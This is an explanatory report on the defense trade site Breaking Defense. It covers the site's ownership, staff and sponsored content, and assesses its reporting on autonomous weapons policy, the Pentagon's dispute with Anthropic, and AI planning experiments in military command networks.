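# Breaking Defense and its reporting on military AI, autonomous weapons and Pentagon AI policy

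## What is Breaking Defense, and who writes and pays for it?

Breaking Defense is a free US news website about defense policy, weapons programs and military technology. It is a trade publication, one that covers an industry for the people who work in it. Such publications are usually funded by advertising from that industry. Its owner, Breaking Media, is a New York company that runs similar sites for other trades, including Above the Law, Dealbreaker, Fashionista and MedCity News. Breaking Defense calls itself the largest news organization in the world devoted to defense, and it aims its reporting at decision-makers in the military, politics and the arms industry. Most of that reporting is about the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

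Two kinds of artificial intelligence recur in the coverage. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train to produce text. Plenty of military AI is neither. In Breaking Defense's *Year in Review / Look Ahead* (2026), an e-book of year-end articles, the reporter Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. listed software that the US military is testing to manage crowded airspace, pick out enemy tanks and speed up submarine construction. He pointed out that many such tools use different forms of machine learning from those behind chatbots.

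### From DoD Buzz to Breaking Media

Before Breaking Defense, its founding editor, Colin Clark, started the defense news site DoD Buzz in 2008 for Military.com, a membership site for soldiers, veterans and their families. His author page, Breaking Defense's *Colin Clark*, also lists a job covering Congress and intelligence for the trade paper Space News, work on national security for Congressional Quarterly, and time as editor of Defense News. Military.com had already used the DoD Buzz name for a free weekly newsletter, which *Military.com Launches “DoD Buzz” Newsletter* announced with 200,000 subscribers.

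Columbia Journalism Review's profile *DoD Buzz* (January 2011) describes something close to a one-man operation. More than three-quarters of the stories had Clark's byline. He wrote two or three a day, proofread them himself, chose the photographs and posted the results. He tried to stand out in a crowded field with a lighter voice, close attention to Congress (which decides defense spending), and video, including marketing films from weapons makers that he said he put up "as soon as they come in". He also published opinion pieces by industry insiders. The profile's writer, Michael Canyon Meyer, thought the marketing films and insider opinion pieces were as far as the site strayed from journalism proper. Military.com and its parent, the jobs company Monster, sold advertising against the stories. Meyer expected others to copy the model of a cheap site with a select readership.

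Clark was among the first to do so. By May 2011 he was working for the internet company AOL, which was opening AOL Industry, a group of trade sites that would be free to read and have no print edition. Reuters' *AOL creates professional division* (2011) named him as editor of the defense site. The head of the group, Jay Kirsch, had run the company that published Space News. Kirsch told Reuters that trade publishers had innovated less than consumer media, and he wanted to give executives the video, design and social features of a consumer site. He also planned to follow the Huffington Post's example by inviting industry executives to join the discussion.

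AOL Defense opened that summer. MediaPost's *HuffPo Launches AOL Industry Unit, HuffPo Canada* (2011) listed it as "coming soon" on May 26, and on July 13 AOL (2011) announced AOL Government as the third site in the group. AOL Energy was the first, so the defense site must have opened between those dates. Breaking Media bought it in 2013, according to *Breaking Defense*, an author biography on Small Wars Journal, a site about irregular warfare. The biography lists "senior defense industry contributors" alongside the journalists and analysts, so Kirsch's idea of giving executives a voice continued after AOL sold the site.

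The staff stayed small for some years. When the company redesigned the site in 2019, it already had Clark, Freedberg and Paul McLeary as reporters. Breaking Defense (2019) introduced Theresa Hitchens as writer on aviation and space, Barry Rosenberg as contributing editor on cyber and networks, and David Smith as managing director on the business side. It also opened a networks and cybersecurity channel, intended to extend its existing work on AI. According to the announcement, the defense market was growing and the parent company was investing in it.

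Aaron Mehta succeeded Clark as editor in chief on July 6, 2021. He came from Defense News, where he had spent more than eight years and risen to deputy editor. Before that, he worked at the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. Clark moved to Australia to set up Breaking Defense's first Asian bureau. When it announced the change, the publication reported strong growth in readers, advertising clients and revenue, but gave no figures.

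### The newsroom in 2026

By July 2026 the staff list was several times as long as in 2019, and Clark was no longer on it. Breaking Defense had separate reporters for the Army, the Navy and Marine Corps, air warfare, space, the Pentagon, Congress and the defense business, and networks. It had two editors for Europe, in Belfast and Milan, a Middle East bureau chief, an Indo-Pacific bureau chief who divided his time between Singapore and Melbourne, and a correspondent in Jerusalem. Contributors wrote from Warsaw, Stockholm, London and the Paris area, and another covered Latin America.

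Nobody on it had AI as a sole beat. The subject falls to whoever covers the program in question:

- Theresa Hitchens has the space beat, which brings in satellites and the intelligence agencies that use AI to read their images. She once directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva.
- Mark Pomerleau covers battlefield networks, data, cyber operations and electronic warfare (the jamming and deceiving of an enemy's signals).
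- Ashley Roque covers the Pentagon, the White House and the National Security Council, and so the orders and reorganizations that decide who controls AI programs.

Michael Marrow, who covers air warfare, could also be included, because the Air Force's drone program depends on software that flies the aircraft. Under this arrangement, a typical AI story probably comes from someone who knows the military service or the contract better than the algorithm. The arrangement also broadens the coverage. In early December 2026, the AI page of Breaking Defense had items on the National Security Agency's call for new encryption, headquarters software that does not suit a battalion in the field, and former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll's move to OpenAI.

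Freedberg is the closest the site has to an AI specialist, though he also covers other subjects. He began covering defense in 1997 at National Journal, a Washington magazine on politics and policy, and has degrees from Harvard, Cambridge and Georgetown. He joined Breaking Defense in 2011, its first year, and was deputy editor for its first decade, writing about technology and strategy, especially in the Army. He then became contributing editor for "Advanced Technologies", covering cyber, robotics and AI, and still held that post in July 2026. In September his author page listed recent stories on a new drone-buying office and on the Pentagon's plan to remove the products of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which Anthropic was suing to stop. Other stories covered a late satellite network, 3D printing and miniature nuclear power cells.

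Defense reporting in Washington is a small field, and many of these people have worked together before. Mehta, Hitchens, Pomerleau, the congressional reporter Valerie Insinna and both overseas bureau chiefs wrote for or edited Defense News. All four business executives also worked there or on its launch.

### Advertising and sponsored articles

Breaking Defense is free to read and sells advertising. Its *2024 Media Information* (2024), a brochure for advertisers, puts the daily newsletter at 60,000 subscribers and the website at 750,000 visits a month. About 29 percent of subscribers, or roughly 17,000 people, open the newsletter on a given day. These are the publication's own figures, which it uses to sell ads. An audience of this size can attract advertisers because a contractor selling drones gains more from reaching a few thousand officers, officials and congressional staff than from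 reaching a mass audience.

Advertisers can buy banners or a full-screen advertisement that appears before the home page loads, sponsor webcasts and events, or pay for "lead generation", which means collecting contact details from possible customers, often by making readers register for a report or a webcast. The company's brand studio also produces articles, white papers, videos and research to meet an advertiser's objectives, and one of its listed services is "Branded Journalism".

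In 2019 Breaking Defense told readers that new features called the E-Brief and the Multimedia Report were coming, and promised more video, webcasts and "other new forms of journalism". Its 2024 brochure lists both among the packages it sells to marketers, along with Pathfinder, Spotlight and Digital Dialogue. A sponsor can pay for a product without writing it, so readers cannot tell from the name alone whether the sponsor also wrote it.

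Breaking Defense labels paid articles "Sponsored Post" above the headline, where a news story shows its channel, though some carry both labels, as in "Sponsored Post, Networks & Digital Warfare". Three sponsored articles on AI run under the Digital Dialogue name. One is about protecting AI models from attack, one urges the military to get software and AI agents to the front lines faster, and one is about using AI in weapons factories. All three have the byline "By Breaking Defense".

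That byline could mislead readers. Breaking Defense's *Securing the AI flank to provide trusted decision-making capabilities* (2026), the first of the three, is a conversation with a company executive, Mandy Satterwhite. It has an Air Force photograph at the top and opens like an ordinary interview, with Breaking Defense asking the questions. The piece carries a label and the line "presented by", but a reader who arrives from a search engine, or who copies the author and title into a footnote, could easily cite an advertisement as the newsroom's work.

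Bylines on sponsored posts vary too. Of those on Breaking Defense's autonomous-systems page, three have the house byline and one is signed by Epirus, a company that makes microwave weapons against drones. Epirus argues in its post that cheap autonomous machines can now destroy very expensive conventional weapons and that the United States needs a new doctrine to match. A reader who knows what Epirus sells can allow for its commercial interest, but the house byline doesn't help readers do this. The sponsored posts on both pages assume that the military needs more AI or more autonomy, and differ only on where to put it.

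Breaking Defense lists separate addresses for news tips and advertising on its staff page, and lists its editorial team apart from its business leadership. Neither that page nor its brochure for advertisers includes a rule on what sales staff may ask of reporters or on who writes the sponsored posts. The editorial list includes a managing editor for special projects, Casey Laughman, who previously edited custom content for the publisher Sightline Media. His desk may well handle the paid work, which would keep it away from the beat reporters, but this is a guess based on his job title.

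The e-book on 2025 is a good place to look for a sponsor's influence because it contains both advertising and journalism. Its cover has the words "Sponsored by". Mehta wrote the introduction after the Pentagon had forced its press corps out of the building. An advertisement from General Atomics, a California drone maker, follows the introduction. It promotes the company's YFQ-42A, an unmanned jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. In the advertisement, which ends with the words "Ready today," General Atomics claims that no other aircraft offers the same real capability.

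Later in the same volume, Marrow writes about the contest in which the YFQ-42A was competing. The Air Force had paid two companies, General Atomics and the start-up Anduril, to build prototypes of what it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and was due to choose a design for production in 2026. Marrow reported that it might pick one company, more than one, or an outsider without a contract, and that Northrop Grumman had just emerged as a contender. He wrote that much testing remained and that the drones could be in service by the end of the decade, which is far from "ready today". The article includes no note that one of the competitors had advertised in the book.

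Nothing in Marrow's piece favors General Atomics. It had already run on the website on December 30, 2025, as one of the year-end articles Mehta had asked his reporters to write, so the sponsor did not order it for the e-book. Roque's article is even less favorable to the company. She reported that the Army was getting rid of its "obsolete" Gray Eagle drone and named General Atomics as the manufacturer. Her article appears a few pages after an advertisement whose small print lists Gray Eagle as a trademark.

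The passage most favorable to the company is in the Middle East review by Agnes Helou, the regional bureau chief. She recalled an on-camera interview in which David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft business, said Saudi Arabia might buy up to 200 of the new combat drones and 130 of an older type. Breaking Defense attributed the numbers to Alexander, but the e-book gives no Saudi confirmation of them. Such interviews are routine in the trade press whether or not the company advertises, though a manufacturer seeking export orders would welcome the coverage.

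## What has it reported on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's AI ethics rules?

In 2017 the Pentagon was relying on its Third Offset Strategy to stay ahead of Russia and China by pairing soldiers with AI. Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, argued that people and machines together would outperform either alone. Freedberg wrote three articles that year on how the pairing goes wrong. The first, Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, drew on a conference at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. Suchi Saria, who studies AI in medicine, said at the conference that learning systems perform worse as soon as conditions differ from their training data. She said the systems need to recognize when that happens and tell the person in charge.

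Freedberg (2017) looked at people who had to take over from a machine, or should have, in a second *Artificial Stupidity* article published on June 5. In 2009, the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disengaged. The startled crew stalled the jet, and it crashed into the sea, killing 228 people. In 2016, a Tesla's software apparently failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was used to letting the car drive itself, did not brake either.

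The military example was the Patriot, an Army missile system that shot down two allied aircraft in 11 launches in 2003. Much of its software came from an older system designed to stop nuclear missiles. Nearly everything on that system's radar would have been hostile, so the software was biased toward firing. After a Patriot killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado, the Army put its launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Then a sensor glitch falsely showed an incoming missile. According to Breaking Defense, an officer ordered "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired and killed a US Navy pilot.

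Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, picked all three cases. The Patriot history drew heavily on a paper by the Army psychologist John Hawley that CNAS had published. Because the three disasters were chosen for their resemblance, they can show how a handoff fails but not how often. Freedberg did report that, in the Tesla case, one federal safety agency held the company blameless and said its system had already saved lives. *As if people weren't dumb enough* (Crowder, 2017) brought the articles' argument to readers outside the defense industry the same day, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

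### ATLAS and the "killer robot" headlines

Two years later Freedberg wrote about the same problem in tank turrets. The Army had asked industry for ideas on ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which was supposed to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than a crew could by hand. The news site Quartz ran the story under a headline about "AI-Powered Killing Machines", and Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) rebutted it.

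Freedberg got his account of ATLAS from two Army engineers, Don Reago and Bob Stephan. It would compare images from several sensors and give the crew a list of "objects of interest". The crew could add or delete items, or switch the system off. Once someone chose an object, ATLAS would swing the gun toward it, and the gunner would look through the sights and decide whether to shoot. Stephan said the gunner had to press a palm switch before the firing pin could reach the weapon.

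Freedberg wrote near the top of the article that ATLAS would be "physically incapable" of pulling the trigger, but conceded further down that an engineer could rig a motor to press the switch. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley and the project's best-known critic, told him the human approval step "could easily be eliminated". Russell also feared automation bias, in which a hurried operator approves whatever the machine suggests. Scharre thought even the color of the box around a target could matter, since bright red would encourage soldiers to shoot and yellow would make them cautious.

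Two days later, Freedberg (2019) was harder on the Army in a follow-up, *Fear & Loathing In AI*. He blamed the headlines partly on the Army's clumsy wording, which had blindsided the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and partly on "very real loopholes" in Pentagon policy. Defense One's *US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) had already reported that the Army was rewriting its request to stress human control and drafting talking points to match. Quartz replied with *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, which used Freedberg's reporting against the Army, including his finding that some people in the Pentagon had known how ATLAS sounded before Quartz wrote about it.

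Freedberg's description of the design has held up better than the assurances about what the Army wanted. Reago had told Freedberg that in 30 years no senior Army leader had spoken to him about taking the human out of the loop. In June, Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019) reported that the Army's acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, was ordering an experimental ATLAS turret, with the original safeguards, for live firing a year later. At an Army conference that autumn, Jette described a turret whose AI could tell a Volkswagen from an infantry fighting vehicle and then "shoot it". He said developers could add an interface afterwards for any "safety concerns", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

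### The ethics principles and Directive 3000.09

The loopholes were in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and nothing in the text requires a person to approve each shot.

Breaking Defense has not always got this right. In its second ATLAS article, Scharre had already told Freedberg that the supposed human-in-the-loop rule was "a common misconception". Yet in 2021, reporting on remarks by General Mike Murray, the site described the rule as "official Defense Department policy". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted that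 sentence and replied, "It is not." The mistake was common among the officers the site covers. Murray believed in the rule too, as did an Army colonel whose job was to develop defenses against drones.

The Pentagon reissued the directive on January 25, 2023. Breaking Defense covered the release that day, having been the first to report some details of the revision the previous May. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, called the new version "not a major policy change" and said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. The report wrongly presented a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group as the body that would carry out the senior review. A few lines later, it quoted Horowitz as saying that the group would only assemble the paperwork and that senior officials would still decide.

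Under the text of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief and all three must agree again. Among other things, they check that the weapon will keep to the area and time its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

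- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.
- Systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may aim only at equipment.
- Systems that defend drones and other unmanned vehicles, on the same two conditions.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

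ATLAS, as its engineers described it, belongs to the first group. If the Army later let the software choose its own targets, the modified weapon would generally need the full review, which partly answers Russell. But in a case of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both approvals. The waiver does not cover the legal reviews, which a separate paragraph requires.

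About two weeks after the release, Freedberg's analysis for Breaking Defense, *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), argued that the longer text would make autonomous weapons easier to build because it added ethics principles and a usable procedure but still banned no weapons. The phrase "green light" came from Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group. Scharre said the old version had left officials unsure whom to ask for a review.

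The new directive's text supports most of this. It provides for a standing group to advise program managers, and it includes a full-page flowchart, which meets Allen's request for a diagram. He had also asked for a rule on when a retrained AI model needs a fresh review, and a weapon must now go back to the reviewers if its algorithms change substantially. The directive doesn't ban any category of weapon, but it can stop weapons case by case, because under the flowchart a system that the reviewers reject must not be developed or fielded.

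The directive repeats five AI ethics principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed them in 2019. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means Pentagon staff must remain accountable for how they use AI, take steps against unintended bias, and understand how it works. The AI must have defined uses and pass tests for those uses, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Freedberg summarized the principles as a demand that AI programs not be "black boxes" with biased or false results. His summary omits the ability to switch AI off, which is arguably the most important principle for a weapon.

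Freedberg also misread an exemption. The 2012 directive had already exempted automatic defenses against massed attacks from review, and the new one extends this to "networked defense". He quoted the extension as covering cases where the weapon "is not co-located", and took it to mean that the human supervisor could now be somewhere else. If the network failed, he wrote, the weapon could still fire with nobody watching. But the directive's sentence continues "with the installation", so it refers to a weapon some distance from the base it protects. The exemption still covers only systems that let an operator stop an attack, and the text gives no permission to fire once the link is down. Another source, Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University, had a stronger point about the exemption for unmanned vehicles. Almost any shot by a drone deep in enemy territory can be called self-defense, and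 enemy tanks usually have people inside.

When Freedberg asked whether any weapon had been through the review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". He inferred that either no program had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Allen believed that no part of the Pentagon had even tried to put a weapon through the review, and took this as proof that the process was demanding. By 2023 the Pentagon had stopped answering the question. That January it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons, and it had not replied to Freedberg's renewed questions when his article ran.

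Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons read the revision similarly. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that it did "not radically change" the 2012 policy and called it an inadequate response to the dangers. Tan (2026) wrote in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### A treaty or best practices

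The main American argument against a treaty was also about definitions. In February 2023, 33 countries of the Americas met in Costa Rica and called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The next month, before a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the State Department gave Freedberg a detailed statement of its position. Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023) takes its title from that statement.

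The department argued that governments could not negotiate a ban while they disagreed about what to ban. Freedberg noted that a broad definition would include an old-fashioned landmine, while China's proposal covered only indiscriminate weapons that no human oversees and no one can shut off. American officials also thought a treaty would miss other dangers, such as software that misidentifies a hospital as a military base and misleads the person who fires. They preferred a non-binding declaration of good practice for all military AI, which they had based partly on Directive 3000.09. Klare objected that any state could sign the declaration and then violate it "with impunity".

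The US government got more room in the article than its opponents. Two departments answered Freedberg's questions, while the 33 governments are represented only by a line from their communiqué. This was partly because the main campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, did not respond to repeated requests, so he quoted its public statements. He also posted the State Department's full reply. Freedberg did not challenge one expert's remark that autonomous weapons "aren't being developed yet", although the same article describes Navy and Army air defenses that can already pick targets and fire by themselves. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* gives the case for the other side and judges the communiqué much stronger than the American text.

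Washington did get the endorsements it sought, which CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* records along with a UN resolution, announced the same day, that called for a study of autonomous weapons. The treaty has moved more slowly. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many states at a UN meeting wanted one, and that Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the target. Governments met again at the UN in Geneva in March 2026.

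### From Replicator to the break with Anthropic

Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept changing which office buys its autonomous weapons. Under President Biden it started Replicator, a program to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, mainly for use in the Pacific. The Trump administration's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, "essentially absorbed" it, as Breaking Defense put it. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), in Defense One, describes another office over unmanned systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created in July 2026. A former Pentagon AI chief told Freedberg that the new drone-buying office might prove "a master stroke" or might end up like the F-35, a fighter jet notorious for delays and cost. By December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), officials were setting up a command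 for autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides what military AI may do. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk.

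Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* quoted both sides at length. The Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in either use but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some uses could undermine democratic values and that others were beyond what the technology could do safely. He offered to keep working with the military if the two limits stayed, or to help it change suppliers if they did not. The report was fair to both sides but did not mention Directive 3000.09. Readers who had missed the site's 2023 coverage would not have learned from the report that the Pentagon's own policy permits autonomous weapons after a review, and that Parnell was therefore describing a current intention rather than a rule. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous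 Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published within days, was much more pessimistic and concluded that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

The site added its own reporting in July, when Freedberg obtained internal memos. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed that the deadline for removing the company's software had slipped twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. A March 6 memo, first reported by CBS News, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. A second memo, dated April 2, restarted the count and moved it to September 29. The two memos were almost identical, except that the April version no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", a deletion Freedberg did not explain.

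He also reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted its contractors finished by September 1. He explained that this would be hard because software firms build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know which of its programs rely on Claude. The article wrongly puts the Air Force's own order of May 21 a month and a half after the first Pentagon memo, when the gap was eleven weeks. It also corrected the impression left by the site's February report that Hegseth's label barred virtually any Pentagon contractor from working with Anthropic. The Pentagon had since limited the ban to work on defense contracts.

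Freedberg warned that a judge might force agencies to undo the purge. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) on the technology site Nextgov. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban, but, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) pointed out, the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

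A Pentagon official had already told reporters in August that the department had deleted more than 90 percent of the software and would finish by the end of September, the Turkish outlet Harici reported. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

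## What has it reported on AI in command networks and the Pentagon's AI office?

Breaking Defense has described AI at headquarters as "arguably even more essential" to the US military than armed drones, which get more headlines. Commanders and their staffs have to collect intelligence, decide how to respond and send orders to the front, ideally before the enemy does. The Pentagon's main effort to speed this up is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. Officials now often call it CJADC2, adding "Combined" because the plan includes allies.

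JADC2 has three basic steps. Satellites, radars, ships and aircraft send what they detect to shared networks, where software sorts the data and flags anything important, such as transport ships loading in Chinese ports near Taiwan. Other software then compares the targets with the available weapons and suggests which weapon to use on each. Finally, a commander chooses among the suggestions and gives the orders. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) stresses that JADC2 is "not a single system" but a set of connected ones.

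Freedberg explained in Breaking Defense in early 2023 why the military wanted AI in its command networks. Staff officers often had to retype numbers into spreadsheets or copy them onto sticky notes because their networks could not exchange data. He quoted a general's 2021 estimate that about 98 percent of the data from North America's early-warning radars went unanalyzed.

Freedberg was writing about the return of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which test JADC2 technology with real headquarters staff. The commands that defend North America had run the first four in 2021. According to DefenseScoop (2023), a competing news site, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks then told the CDAO to relaunch the series. Experiments V to VIII took place during 2023. They were meant to test commercial and military software for long-range strikes, supply, the evacuation of civilians, and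 nuclear command and control. The last one ran from December 4 to 15 and aimed for a "minimum viable capability", a first version good enough to use. Freedberg's story was a preview based on the Pentagon's announcement and an email from the officer in charge, so it covers the experiments' purpose but not their results.

Army Major Andrew Durfee told Breaking Defense in late 2026 that headquarters software relies on a brigade's large staff and bulky generators to run the laptops, routers and servers. This is partly why battalions have trouble with it.

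### The Joint Fires Network

The Joint Fires Network handles the second step, matching weapons to targets, in a possible war with China. One official described the problem as "who should shoot who?" US Indo-Pacific Command ran the project under the Pentagon's research chief until October 1, 2025, when it became a regular acquisition program under Major General Luke Cropsey of the Air Force. Breaking Defense's *Joint Fires Network will complete transition from R&D to acquisition program* (2025) reported the move a week before it happened. It said the new office would keep the existing contractors and combine staff from the Air Force, the Navy, the Defense Information Systems Agency and, to a lesser extent, the Army. An Air Force article, Blumenstein's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*, confirms that the office opened on that date.

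Freedberg made the network sound more finished in his year-end review, Breaking Defense's *Artificial intelligence is everywhere* (2025), than the site had in September. He wrote that it "uses AI to assign enemy targets to US weapons on a massive scale" and that the Pentagon now considered it mature. The September story said only that the network "tries to apply AI" to the problem. Blumenstein does not mention AI, and quotes the colonel in charge, Alex Constantine, as saying that his office had to turn a prototype into something the military could manage and expand. The September story dates the network to 2019, but Freedberg's review calls it "roughly three-year-old".

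### DASH-2 and the 400-fold speed-up

The Air Force's main contribution to JADC2 is the Advanced Battle Management System. In 2025, the team behind it held three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, or Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers spent about two weeks building planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of military staff working without AI.

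Freedberg covered the second experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (September 2025). Each plan, or "course of action", was one option for a commander to consider. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff officers had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI had produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". That is 320 seconds per plan for the officers and 0.8 for the AI, so Freedberg calculated that the AI was 400 times faster.

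The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the time spent writing plans. The general said that some of the AI's plans would not work as written and that a person would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and Freedberg pointed out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. If an officer spent one minute checking each AI plan, and the human plans needed no checking, the AI's speed advantage would shrink from 400-fold to about fivefold.

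Freedberg also called the result "radically faster" than the seven-fold gain in the first experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that the earlier figure was for a whole staff making decisions with AI. That staff had already worked through a similar scenario without AI, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

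The Air Force published its own article on DASH-2, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. It is more enthusiastic than Freedberg's story but describes the task more exactly. Seven teams built tools to "match effectors", which means picking the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. An Air Force colonel said the next experiment would move on to generating courses of action. General Claude had also used the term "courses of action" for DASH-2, but "battle plans" in the Breaking Defense headline suggests something much broader than choosing weapons.

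The two accounts give fairly similar speeds. Henley reported that two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which is at least 1.7 a second, compared with 1.25 in the general's example.

The two accounts differ more on errors. Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The general's remarks don't necessarily contradict this, because the officers may have made just as many mistakes, and neither account gives an error rate for them. But Henley also mentioned a case in which 70 percent of recommendations were valid, and one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. Freedberg left out the Air Force's claim that people and software were equally accurate, although the service had published it days before the conference. He implied that errors had increased since DASH-1, when the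 Air Force had also said that people and software were equally error-prone.

The software in DASH-2 may have made its weather mistakes because it never received the weather data. General Claude's example, which The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quoted in full, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy conditions. In a later Air Force article, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, officials explained that the simulations had not fully included weather in any of the 2025 experiments. In the third experiment, staff added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Missing data would make the mistake easier to fix, but a tool that plans an infrared attack without checking for clouds still needs supervision.

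By December, Freedberg was describing the errors more strongly. He wrote in his year-end review that some plans had ignored a detail that "ensured the mission would fail". The general had said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that some might need only a small change.

Breaking Defense did better with the third experiment. The Air Force had announced that the best AI tool produced courses of action that were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid", against 48 percent for people, who took about 19 minutes. For Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the site interviewed the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, and he qualified the comparison heavily:

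- Most of the people had trained for air operations, but some of the problems involved ships or electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
- They worked under deliberate time pressure with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally used.
- Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and all the text so that its software could read them.
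- Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison is also between the single best tool and the human planners as a group. The follow-up interview added these qualifications, none of which was in the Air Force's article. The Air Force ran another DASH in 2026, this time with a Space Force officer leading the crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes work on shared software and faster buying but gives no new accuracy figures.

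### From the JAIC to the "Super Intelligence Office"

Freedberg also wrote most of the site's early coverage of the Pentagon's central AI office. The office began in summer 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, with a staff of four, and by May 2020 it had 175 people, counting contractors. Its founding director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said it needed to keep growing and wanted its own authority to buy technology. It also needed cloud computing, but a legal fight was delaying JEDI, the contract for a Pentagon-wide cloud. Breaking Defense's *Joint AI Center Turns To Air Force cloudONE As JEDI Stalls* reported that Shanahan would use an Air Force service in the meantime.

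Another of Freedberg's stories covered a study by the research organization RAND that recommended giving the JAIC more power over the services' budgets. Breaking Defense said the recommendation was no surprise because the JAIC had commissioned the study. A colleague, Brad D. Williams, covered the JAIC's plans for rapid growth under its next director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marines.

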